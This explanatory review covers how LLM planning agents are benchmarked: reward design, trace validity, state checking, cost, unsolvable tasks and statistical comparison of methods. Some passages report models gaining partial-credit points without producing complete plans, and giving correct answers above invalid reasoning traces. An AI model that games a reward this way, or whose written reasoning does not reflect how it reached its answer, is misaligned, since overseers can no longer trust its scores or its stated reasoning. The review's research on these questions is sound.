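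| Reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit and final pass | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Whole categories and final pass | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Final pass only | 0.0% | 44.3% |

The smaller model collapsed in all five runs when only a perfect plan earned a reward. It had solved no tasks before training, and this training method compares each attempt with the average of its group, so a group of eight attempts that all score zero provides no training signal. The larger model solved 0.6% of tasks before training and learned equally well from all three rewards, within the margin of error.

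The larger model met 74.2% of the hard constraints after training with partial credit and 60.8% after training on final passes alone, but its final pass rate was no higher. Partial credit therefore seems to have earned the model extra points without helping it produce more complete plans, though the results varied too much between runs to be sure.

Differences in the rewards may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Zhu and colleagues added five terms: the share of constraints met in each of the two categories, a point for completing each category, and a point for a perfect plan. A plan that met all ten of its commonsense constraints and nine of ten hard ones would satisfy 95% of its constraints but earn only 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9 of 5 points, or 58% of the reward. Training would therefore still strongly reward meeting the last constraint. Partial credit in the experiment by Shang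 and colleagues included no such bonus for completion.

Some scoring schemes give partial credit but still provide an incentive to meet every requirement. Bui and colleagues add a bonus for a valid plan to the scores for individual constraints. *ShopSimulator* (2026), which trains shopping assistants, compares a reward that averages the scores for each requirement with one that multiplies them. If an item fully meets three requirements and half meets a fourth, the average is 0.875 and the product is 0.5.

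Two more studies offer weaker support for the worry about easy points. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) trained models to follow several instructions at once and found most of the improvement in constraints a program can easily check, such as length and punctuation. Gains were small where a constraint depended on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language, but constraints of that kind may be hard to teach this way whatever the reward.

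Zhao and colleagues suspect that generous rewards teach a model to satisfy local constraints without making the whole plan consistent. Their first batch of about 1,000 training tasks brought no clear gains and made the model worse at following general instructions. They then favoured tasks with a clearly defined best solution. Training on 300 such tasks raised the average score on three instruction-following tests by 7.1 points, compared with 0.8 for a similar number of tasks with looser solutions. The two sets contained different tasks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. The researchers say this effect needs more systematic study.

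The best-supported conclusion is that the effect of partial credit in training depends on the model's initial ability. Partial credit helps a model that can't yet solve any tasks, but it can hold back one that sometimes solves them but finds half-right answers much easier to produce. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did better when they started with partial rewards and then switched to all-or-nothing rewards than when they had all-or-nothing rewards throughout. But Zhu and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a similar schedule, and the smaller model did worse than with partial credit throughout (27.1% compared with 39.9%).

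### Why benchmarks report both scores

Once a program has checked every constraint, it can calculate both scores without further checks. The two scores together are also more informative than either alone, as agents C and D show. *DeepPlanning*, *Bank-World*, *ClawForge*, *PlanningBench* and TravelPlanner all report both.

When the scores disagree, though, someone still has to decide which agent is better. One way to do this is to say how much a point of credit on a failed task is worth compared with a point on a complete plan. If that value is v, an agent's overall worth is

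exact score + v × (partial credit − exact score).

In *ClawForge*, Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest exact score, 45.3%, and partial credit of 78.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex has the highest partial credit, 82.4%, but ranks fourth on the exact score with 40.6%. If partial credit has weight v and the exact score has weight 1 − v, GPT-5.3-Codex ranks above Claude Opus 4.6 when v is more than about 0.56. For o3 and Qwen3-Max on trip-planning tasks, the break-even value is about 0.43. The benchmarks don't specify v because it depends on the user. A travel agent who reviews every itinerary might choose a high v, and a company that books automatically would choose one close to 0.

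Average partial credit and completion rate also can't show which constraints an agent breaks. On tasks about repairing outdated records in *ClawForge*, o3 and GPT-5.3-Codex both earned 67.6% partial credit, but o3 completed 33.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex completed 13.0%. A user would want to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex usually makes a harmless omission at the end or leaves the wrong record in place. A table of failures for each checkpoint would show this, and the scorer already has the data to produce one.

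## What does a correct final plan leave out?

Even if a benchmark had one proven answer for every task, a parser that never misread a plan and enough trials to average out luck, its scores would measure only how often an agent ends up with the right plan. They would leave out how the agent found that plan, what it did along the way, how much the run cost, and whether it would notice a task that has no solution.

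### Right answers from wrong reasoning

It is hard to test whether a reasoning model's correct plan comes from a correct trace (the reasoning it writes before answering), because most traces are pages of loose English that no program can check.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, got around this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 × 30 cells. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells it has found but not yet examined. At each step, A* examines the listed cell with the lowest value of

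f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The trace records each cell that A* lists or examines, so a program can replay it. A trace is invalid if, for example, it goes through a wall, examines a cell that was never on the list, or leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

The researchers trained models on 500,000 mazes with different kinds of trace and tested them on 1,000 new ones:

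| Traces used in training | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Traces taken from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on unrelated traces never wrote a valid trace, but it found slightly more correct paths than the model trained on correct traces. A scorer that checks only the path would rank it first.

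Further training can make a model's answers correct more often but its traces valid less often. After reinforcement learning, a model trained on a different type of maze produced correct paths 89.1% of the time, up from 56.2%, while its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with school-style arithmetic problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. In one example, the model has to add a manatee's salivary glands to its other organs. There are 21 glands per manatee and 21 manatees per salt marsh, so a model that adds the number of manatees instead still gets the right total. The researchers' checker catches this error because it looks at which quantities each step uses.

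Their model was trained only on valid traces. On problems with 15 operations, the most in its training data, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. With 23 operations, the figure was 31.6%. Some of those answers may have been lucky, since always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. A separate maze experiment showed a similar pattern, and luck is a less plausible explanation for a long correct path. The share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 87.9% on mazes as hard as those in training to 51.8% on the hardest ones.

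The two studies' results conflict on how much the content of a trace matters. Meaningful traces clearly helped on arithmetic problems with 20 operations, where the model trained on correct traces scored 83.3%, compared with 16.5% for one trained on traces from other problems and 18.0% for one trained without traces. But when Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace, the model still scored 83.9%, although none of its traces passed the checker.

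The models are small, and an invalid trace doesn't prove that a model did no sound reasoning internally. But the results show that a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning written above it is valid, especially on problems harder than those in training.

A model can also rely on a habit that happens to fit the test. In the arithmetic training problems, the question always concerned the last quantity in a chain of calculations, so a model that worked to the end of the chain appeared to choose exactly the steps it needed. When the researchers asked about a different quantity and left the rest of the text unchanged, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with many irrelevant facts. Most of those steps belonged to the old chain.

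### Recall and familiar names

An agent may also remember a plan, or how people usually solve a type of puzzle, instead of working out a plan itself. Researchers test for this by replacing the names in a task, such as changing "stack" to a random string. The task is logically the same, and a conventional planner solves it just as easily.

Corrêa and colleagues did this with their 360 newly generated tasks:

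| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The first column alone doesn't show that GPT-5 depends on familiar names much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro does. The tasks were new, so the drop isn't evidence of memorised answers. Names also carry useful information, since anyone who reads "drive truck" can guess what the action does.

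Renaming doesn't remove all familiarity either. In its reasoning traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in those four domains and by seven in the four it never identified, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its high score. However, a model might recognise a domain without naming it in its trace.

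La Malfa and colleagues reported that Gemini-3-flash scored 97.0% on PlanBench's Mystery Blocksworld, a published set of renamed tasks. Published tasks can end up in training data, so this score is weaker evidence that the model didn't recall the answers than a similar score on new tasks with new random names would be.

### What the agent does along the way

An agent that manages hospital beds might try to put a patient in a dirty bed, get an error message, and then finish the job correctly. A check of the final state would show nothing wrong.

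In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) checked every action rather than only the final plan. They wrote 50 tasks, ten in each of five domains. Three are classic planning domains, namely Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and Logistics (trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages). The two new ones are LoadBalancing, where the agent assigns internet traffic to servers with limited capacity, and Hospital, where it assigns patients to suitable beds. Eight tasks in each domain have a solution and two don't. The agent reads a description in English, while a hidden PDDL model determines which actions are possible.

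The researchers tested each agent system in two settings. Offline, the system returns a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable. Online, it acts one step at a time, using software tools that either show the current state or change it. An action with an unmet precondition ends the attempt immediately, as if it had caused real harm.

They tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) with six prompting strategies offline and three agent architectures online, for 1,800 attempts in total. These are averages over the four models, with success measured on the 40 solvable tasks:

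| Method | What it does | Success | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | | | |
| Direct | Asks for the plan | 35.0% | 1,500 |
| Chain of thought | Reasons step by step first | 47.5% | 4,300 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Sketches subgoals first | 45.0% | 2,900 |
| Step-Back | Lists the constraints first | 38.8% | 3,000 |
| Self-Refine | Drafts, criticises and revises | 34.4% | 7,100 |
| Tree of Thoughts | Compares several partial plans | 27.5% | 32,300 |
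| **Online** | | | |
| ReAct | Alternates reasoning and tool calls | 23.1% | 25,600 |
| Reflexion | Adds notes about rejected tool calls | 20.6% | 28,700 |
| Critic | Adds a review of each proposed action | 19.4% | 45,100 |

GPT-4o scored highest both offline (77.5%, with chain of thought) and online (40.0%, with ReAct). Every model did worse online than offline.

The online setting isn't inherently harder, because an agent can use four tool calls to get the same information as an offline planner, then work out a complete plan and carry it out. The limit on tool calls was high enough for every successful offline plan. The lower online scores therefore come from how the agents worked, including how the architecture presented the task to the model.

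#### How the researchers classified failures

Each failed attempt at a solvable task went into exactly one category:

- **Malformed output:** the scorer could not read a plan (offline only).
- **Precondition violation:** the agent chose an action that was impossible in the current state.
- **Goal not reached:** every action was possible, but the final state didn't meet the goal.
- **Timeout:** the agent ran out of tool calls (online only).
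- **False abstention:** the agent declared a solvable task unsolvable.

Plans with impossible actions made up 89% of offline failures, and precondition violations made up 84% of online ones. These failure categories can separate methods that have almost the same score. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite solved 10 of the 40 tasks with direct prompting and 9 with chain of thought. With direct prompting, 8 more plans could be carried out but missed the goal, and the other 22 contained an impossible action or were unreadable. With chain of thought, those counts were 2 and 29. If an impossible action can do damage, direct prompting was clearly safer for this model, although its accuracy was only 2.5 points higher.

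#### Acting without looking

Online agents could check the current state before each action, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. They checked before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the attempts in which an agent took any action, it never checked.

An agent's record of the current state can become inaccurate during a task. In the Hospital domain, moving a patient leaves the old bed dirty. If an agent doesn't account for this and sends the next patient there, the attempt ends. Checking the current state first would have shown that the bed was dirty.

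Lack of checking can't be the whole explanation for the lower online scores, because offline planners can't check the state either and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that online agents commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan, but they didn't test this, for example by forcing agents to plan first. Adding a critic didn't help, perhaps because it saw the same history as the agent and couldn't check the state itself. The critic also used up tool calls, and timeouts rose from 0.6% of attempts with ReAct to 15.0% with the critic.

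The study ran each configuration only once, and no difference between methods for the same model was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its models are old and weren't trained for long reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models plan much better, but they tested them offline, so their results don't show whether newer agents check the state more often. The study also used a strict rule that ended an attempt after one impossible action. An environment that only reported the error would favour online agents.

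### The cost of a correct plan

The same study shows that a method's score is a poor guide to how many tokens it uses. Self-Refine used about 5 times as many tokens as direct prompting and Tree of Thoughts about 22 times as many, but neither had a higher average success rate than direct prompting. Dividing tokens by success rate gives roughly 4,300 tokens per solved task for direct prompting and 117,000 for Tree of Thoughts. Chain of thought looks like a better use of tokens. It used about three times as many as direct prompting and raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 77.5%, although this gain could be due to chance.

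The Tree of Thoughts result may not apply to search in general. The version tested compared partial plans for the first 18 actions at most and then wrote the rest in one go, but some Logistics tasks need more than 50 actions.

The computing resources required differ even more between language models and conventional planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly outperformed the best planner tested by Corrêa and colleagues. But the planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished in seconds, whereas language models of this kind need large clusters of specialised chips.

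The plan itself can also be wasteful. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives agents travel tasks in which every tool has a price and the agent has to find the cheapest way to finish. A basic tool performs one step and costs between 15 and 25 units. A combined tool performs several consecutive steps, and its price is the sum of the basic prices plus a random amount, which can be negative. If there is a combined tool for every group of consecutive steps except the whole task, there are 15 ways to complete five steps and 127 ways to complete eight.

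"Completed" in this table means that the agent returned the correct answer, and "cheapest route" means that its tool calls exactly matched the cheapest sequence:

| Model | Completed, 5 steps | Cheapest route, 5 steps | Completed, 8 steps | Cheapest route, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 91.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 91.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% | 88.8% | 6.3% |

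On eight-step tasks, the three models score almost the same on final answers but very differently on exact match of their tool calls. Exact match is therefore useful here, and the random prices make ties for the cheapest route unlikely. The answer still needs to be checked, because on five-step tasks GPT-5 followed the cheapest route more often than it returned the right answer. In at least 3.4% of those cases, it made the right calls but did not return the right answer.

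Exact match also doesn't show how much an agent overspent. On eight-step tasks, GPT-5 found the cheapest route more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its average overspend was higher (0.311 compared with 0.127 on the benchmark's scale) because a minority of its runs included repeated or unnecessary calls. Without those runs, GPT-5's average fell to 0.029.

Qian and colleagues also changed prices during some tasks without telling the agent. GPT-5's exact-match rate fell by about 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. Banning a tool lowered the rates less, even though it changed the best route more, probably because the agent received a message about the ban but had to notice the price changes itself.

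Agents that are right equally often can also differ in cost. Sun and colleagues added priced alternative tools to 106 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each planned 82.5% of the tasks correctly, but Claude's plans cost 15% more on the tasks that all five tested models solved.

### Tasks with no solution

Under exact match, a wrong answer and no answer both score 0. An agent with probability p of being right scores p on average if it guesses, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes this argument about right-or-wrong grading in general. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that, of the tests it examined on several popular leaderboards, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

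A benchmark could deduct c points for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so an agent should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, an agent should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. This works badly when the reference isn't the only valid answer. An agent that knows all six valid times for Harold and Patrick's meeting has a one-in-six chance of picking the stored one, so its best strategy is to say nothing.

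Unsolvable tasks avoid this problem because "no plan exists" can be the reference answer, as it is for 256 of the problems in *BANGLAPLAN*. But such tasks are rare. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) compares its benchmark with 13 other interactive ones, only one of which includes impossible tasks. NATURAL PLAN stores a plan for every task, so an agent loses no points if it never considers whether a trip is possible.

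In *Plancraft*, agents craft items in the video game Minecraft, and 17% of the tasks lack a necessary ingredient. An agent that declared every task impossible would get all of these right, so Dagan and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of impossible tasks that the agent identifies with the share of its "impossible" verdicts that are correct. An agent that declares every task impossible gets 100% on the first measure and 17% on the second, for an F1 score of 29%.

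The agents tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and wrongly gave up on a solvable one in one of 1,440 attempts. More than half of the offline successes came from a single Gripper task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. Online, about nine in ten failures ended with an impossible action, so the agents usually made a harmful mistake before wasting much time.

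Newer models do better, but unevenly. Sun and colleagues made tasks unsolvable in four ways and measured how often models refused them:

| Why the task is unsolvable | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory constraints | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Missing information | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| Missing tool | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| Missing image or video | 89% | 16% | 53% |

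GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced correct complete plans for similar shares of solvable tasks, 74.5% and 71.3%. Those scores don't show that Gemini usually invented a plan when it couldn't see the necessary image. A full comparison would also need each model's refusal rate on solvable tasks, because a model that refuses too readily would look good in this table.

### When only the result matters

For many uses, a correct plan is enough. If a program checks a meeting time before sending the invitations, it doesn't matter whether the agent reasoned soundly, remembered a similar case or guessed. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) warns that readable traces can give users false confidence, and describes systems that use an external verifier to test a model's answers. A sound verifier gives the same protection however the agent found its plan.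 It also rejects every plan for an impossible task, although someone still has to limit the number of attempts.

This argument works when the whole plan is available before anyone acts on it, checking it takes little effort, and rejecting it does little harm. Route planning, timetables and most puzzles can meet these conditions. If the verifier runs every time the agent is used, it also matters less that the agent's methods may fail on harder tasks, because users would see a rejection instead of a bad plan.

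The argument is much weaker for an agent that carries out actions as it plans, because a check at the end can't undo a patient transfer or a payment. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest running the validator before each action, so that an impossible one produces an error message instead of doing damage. In their experiments, this would have turned every precondition violation into a mistake the agent could try to correct, but they didn't test how often the agent would succeed.

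## Does a higher score show that one agent system plans better?

Researchers most often use accuracy to argue that one prompting method or multi-agent design beats another. A higher score may reflect better planning, but it may also come from luck, familiarity with the answer format, or help that only one system received.

### A benchmark for disaster response

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with five prompting methods and published enough detail to examine all of these explanations. Each of its 233 tasks describes an emergency in plain English and asks for a plan that combines specialised software tools. The 26 tools do jobs such as forecasting rain, predicting flood depth and counting people in bad weather. Many sound alike, such as one that looks for anomalies in images of forests and another that does the same for cities.

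The agent returns a list of steps without running the tools. Each step has a number, a tool, the tool's inputs and outputs, and any earlier step it depends on. The reference plans have 1 to 9 steps and average 2.5. The exact-match rule compares every part of every step, in order, and the score is 0 if any part differs or if a step is missing or extra.

In a typical flood plan, one tool forecasts rainfall, a second converts the forecast to another format, and a third predicts water depth. An agent that chooses all three tools but feeds the unconverted forecast into the third scores 0. This is reasonable, because the third tool needs the converted data.

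Some other scores of zero are harder to defend. In 32 tasks the plan branches, meaning several steps use the output of the same earlier step. One worked example in the prompts creates an image and then searches it for anomalies, once in forests and once in cities. Either search could come first, but an agent that reverses the reference's order doesn't match it. Chen and colleagues justify the fixed order by saying that later steps use earlier outputs, but neither of these searches uses the other's output.

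The benchmark also reports component scores. *Tool accuracy* is the share of plans in which every tool and step number is right. One stricter score also requires the right inputs and outputs, and another also requires the right dependencies between steps. With direct prompting, Llama-3.3-70B had a tool accuracy of 60.9% but matched only 38.6% of the reference plans.

For each failed plan, a program also finds the *first point of failure*, the earliest step that differs from the reference. Later differences are often consequences of the first. Across 8,523 failed plans, the first failure was a wrong tool in 48.8%, wrong details (mostly inputs and outputs) in 35.8%, and a structural error (mostly unnecessary extra steps) in 15.4%.

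Accuracy fell sharply as plans got longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, got nearly all single-step plans right but only 53–61% of four-step plans, depending on the method. Accumulated errors alone would cause a smaller drop, since a model that got 98% of single steps right would get 92% of four-step plans right. Each step therefore seems to be harder in a longer plan, perhaps because the model has to refer correctly to earlier outputs.

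### Five methods under different conditions

The five methods differ in more than how they plan. This table gives the number of worked examples in each prompt, the approximate number of model calls per task, and the tasks that four of the models solved:

| Method | Examples | Calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0 | 1 | 159 | 126 | 135 | 47 |
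| Chain of thought | 2 | 1 | 169 | 145 | 84 | 78 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 2 | 24 | 171 | 145 | 117 | 38 |
| Reasoning via Planning (RAP) | 3 | 50–200 | 168 | 153 | 80 | 44 |
| ReAct | 4 | 2.5 | 163 | 150 | 144 | 118 |

Tree of Thoughts drafts seven continuations of a plan, has the model vote on them and keeps the best one. RAP searches a tree of partial plans and scores each branch by how useful and consistent the model judges it to be.

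Chen and colleagues conclude that the strongest models do best with search, because Gemini's top score came from Tree of Thoughts and GPT-5.4's from RAP. Gemini's top two scores, 73.39% and 72.53%, differ by 0.9 percentage points, or two tasks (171 against 169). Each score has a standard error of 2.9 points as an estimate of accuracy on new tasks.

GPT-5.4's results are much further apart. It solved 126 tasks with direct prompting and 153 with RAP, a gap of 11.6 points.

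### Counting the tasks that only one system solves

Comparing two standard errors wastes information when both systems attempted the same tasks. A hard task is usually hard for both, so much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out in the difference between their scores. A paired comparison uses only the tasks on which the results differ.

Suppose systems E and F attempt the same 200 tasks:

| | F solves it | F fails |
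|---|---|---|
| **E solves it** | 110 | 24 |
| **E fails** | 10 | 56 |

E solves 134 tasks (67%) and F solves 120 (60%). If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the 7-point difference would have a standard error of 4.8 points and could easily be due to chance.

McNemar's test ignores the 166 tasks with the same result and looks at the other 34. If E and F were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 is

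p = 2 × [C(34, 0) + C(34, 1) + … + C(34, 10)] / 2³⁴ = 0.024.

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is significant in the paired test, although it wasn't in the unpaired comparison. The result depends on how many tasks both systems solved. If E alone had solved 54 tasks and F alone 40, their accuracies would still be 67% and 60%, but p would be about 0.18.

The totals from *DisasterBench* don't show how many tasks both methods solved, but they limit what a paired test could find. With Gemini, the best case for Tree of Thoughts is that it solved all 169 tasks that chain-of-thought solved, plus two more. The test would then give p = 0.5, and any other overlap would give a higher value, so the two-task gap can't be significant.

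GPT-5.4 solved 27 more tasks with RAP than with direct prompting. This difference is statistically significant unless direct prompting solved more than about 70 tasks that RAP missed, which would mean that the same model failed on almost completely different tasks with the two prompts. GPT-5.4 very probably scored higher with RAP for reasons other than the choice of tasks.

Gemini's 12-task gap between direct prompting and Tree of Thoughts falls between these cases. If one method alone solved 20 tasks and the other alone solved 8, p would be 0.04, but with counts of 24 and 12 it would be 0.07. Publishing the result for each task would settle whether the gap is significant, without any new runs.

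Chen and colleagues also ran each method only once. They treat the three methods that used temperature 0 as fully reproducible, but this is doubtful because server load can change a model's output even at that setting.

### Picking the best of several methods

The highest score among five methods is partly due to luck. If all five were equally good and any two gave different results on 30 of the 233 tasks, the highest score would still typically beat the lowest by about nine tasks. The actual gap for Gemini was 12 tasks.

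Comparing every pair of five methods also takes ten tests. If the methods were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 40%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. Holm's less strict version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

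If E had been the best of five methods, its p-value of 0.024 against F would not be significant after either correction. GPT-5.4's gain with RAP would remain significant after the Bonferroni correction as long as direct prompting alone solved no more than about 29 tasks.

Another solution is to choose the method on one set of tasks and measure it on another. Lee and colleagues split NATURAL PLAN's meeting tasks in half and used findings from the first half to write the prompts for their search method, Mind Evolution. It scored 85.0% on that half and 83.8% on the other, so selection inflated the first score only slightly, if at all.

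#### How many tasks a comparison needs

A power calculation estimates how many tasks an evaluator needs to detect a real difference. For a paired comparison with one trial per task, a good approximation is

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference in accuracy worth detecting, and d is the share of tasks on which the two systems get different results, which an evaluator can estimate from a small pilot. The value of z₁ depends on the significance threshold (1.96 for 5%), and z₂ on the desired chance of detecting the difference (0.84 for 80%). If the systems differ on 15% of tasks, the formula gives:

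| Difference to detect | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 |
| 5 points | 470 |
| 2 points | 2,900 |
| 0.86 points (Gemini's top two methods) | 16,000 |

If an evaluator makes ten comparisons and corrects for them by lowering the significance threshold to 0.005, the number of tasks needed rises by about 70%. With 233 tasks and no correction, an evaluator can reliably detect differences of about 7 points.

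### How much of a gain is formatting?

A significant difference in scores can still have little to do with planning. Chen and colleagues described the required format in their prompts but didn't enforce it with software, because they wanted to measure what the models could do unaided. Hardly any plans failed because of badly formed text. But the format also includes conventions that worked examples demonstrate, such as numbering steps from 0 and using a fixed label for the output of an earlier step.

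The first points of failure show where two models improved:

| | Solved | Wrong tool first | Wrong details first | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 126 | 59 | 31 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 145 | 53 | 31 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, RAP | 153 | 29 | 38 | 4 or fewer |
| Ministral-14B, direct | 47 | 67 | 62 | 57 |
| Ministral-14B, ReAct | 118 | 68 | 31 | 16 |

Ministral-14B solved 71 more tasks with ReAct than with direct prompting, but it chose a wrong tool first just as often. It made fewer mistakes with inputs and outputs and added fewer unnecessary steps. ReAct's prompt has four worked examples and direct prompting has none, so the model may have improved mainly by seeing what a finished plan looks like. GPT-5.4's gain with chain of thought also came mostly from adding fewer unnecessary steps. With RAP, GPT-5.4 chose a wrong tool first about half as often, which looks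 more like better planning, although this prompt had examples too.

Giving all five methods the same examples would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the examples. ReAct had the highest average accuracy of the five, 54.3% across the 14 models, but without that test, this result doesn't show that alternating between reasoning and choosing tools helps.

Formatting can have a large effect on scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 135 tasks with direct prompting but only 84 with chain of thought. Chen and colleagues call this "instruction clash", meaning that writing free-form reasoning interferes with producing a strict format. When they reran chain of thought with a setting that forces the model to write valid JSON, it solved 145, 10 more than with direct prompting. But that comparison isn't fair, because they didn't use the setting for direct prompting.

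The counts suggest misnumbered steps as a more specific cause. In the original chain-of-thought run, wrong details were the first error in 114 plans, but at most 12 of these had all the right tools and step numbers. With direct prompting, at least 23 of the 32 such plans did. The program classifies a wrong step number as a wrong detail, and tool accuracy also requires correct step numbers, so a plan numbered from 1 instead of 0 would fail both checks even if everything else were right. Chen and colleagues don't report how often steps were misnumbered.

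### Searching with the scorer's help

Mind Evolution, which Lee and colleagues published in January 2025, is a much larger departure from equal conditions. It improves plans through a process modelled on natural selection:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash writes a first set of plans, which the system divides into four groups.
2. A program scores each plan and lists its problems.
3. The system picks promising plans as "parents". The model plays a critic who discusses their problems, then an author who writes a better plan.
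4. The cycle continues for up to ten generations. Good plans move between groups, and the weakest groups restart from the best plans overall.

By default this produces up to 800 plans per task. The program's comments identify specific errors. In one printed meeting task, they listed a meeting with Steven that fell outside his free hours and named four friends whom the plan left out.

These are the results for 500 meeting tasks, with average calls and costs per task at October 2024 prices:

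| Method | Solved | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one attempt | 20.8% | 1 | $0.001 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, best of up to 800 attempts | 69.4% | 444 | $0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, repeated revision | 62.0% | 484 | $2.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mind Evolution | 85.0% | 406 | $0.52 |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 44.2% | 1 | $0.47 |

The first and fourth rows use the same model, but the rise from 20.8% to 85.0% doesn't measure how much better evolution plans than a single attempt. Evolution used about 400 times as many calls. It also had a modified version of the benchmark's own evaluation program, which a model with one attempt doesn't get, so it could search directly for plans that would score well.

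The 69.4% isn't ordinary accuracy either. The evaluator picks the best of up to 800 attempts, which makes the score a form of pass@800.

The comparison between the search methods is much fairer, because they used the same evaluator and had the same maximum number of plans. Evolution solved 78 more of the 500 tasks than choosing the best of 800 attempts did. That difference would be significant under McNemar's test however many tasks both methods solved.

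The best-of-800 method used the evaluator only to select a plan, while evolution and repeated revision also used its comments. Adding the comments to an otherwise similar version of Mind Evolution raised its success rate on TravelPlanner from 76.1% to 91.1%. The comments reveal TravelPlanner's unstated commonsense rules. A comment about the number of days in a NATURAL PLAN trip could likewise reveal how that benchmark counts travel days.

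Lee and colleagues defend the method by arguing that checking a plan is often easier than finding one. Someone who has a checking program can use this search in practice, and 85.0% is then a fair estimate of what they would get. The checker needs the constraints in a structured form, but a language model may be able to extract them. For TravelPlanner, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash do this several times for each request and took a majority vote. The results fully matched the stored constraints on the validation set.

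The score measures the model, the search and the checker together. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, newer models without a search scored about 85% on samples of the meeting tasks.

Limiting one resource doesn't make conditions equal. *ATLAS* (2025), a multi-agent system for travel planning, allows each method in its comparison at most 120 tool calls. One round of checking inside the system raised its pass rate from 20.6% to 29.4%. This is a more modest kind of help than Mind Evolution's, but the extra round still uses computation that a tool-call limit doesn't count.

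### Do several agents plan better than one?

Multi-agent systems make equal conditions especially important, because several agents usually generate more text than one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold the budget constant. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and instructions for a single agent and four kinds of team. One benchmark was *Plancraft*, the Minecraft crafting test. Another asked for financial analysis. Average success rates were:

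| Design | How it works | *Plancraft* | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Works alone | 56.8% | 34.9% |
| Independent | Agents work separately; the system joins their answers | 17.0% | About 55% |
| Centralised | A lead agent assigns and reviews the work | 28.2% | 63.1% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 33.2% | 60.9% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent, with some direct discussion | 34.6% | 60.4% |

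Every team did worse than the single agent on *Plancraft* and better on financial analysis. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily agents can divide the work. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. In financial analysis, however, agents can usefully study regulations, company filings and operations at the same time.

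The independent team's result is weak evidence against asking several agents for a plan, because the system joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.

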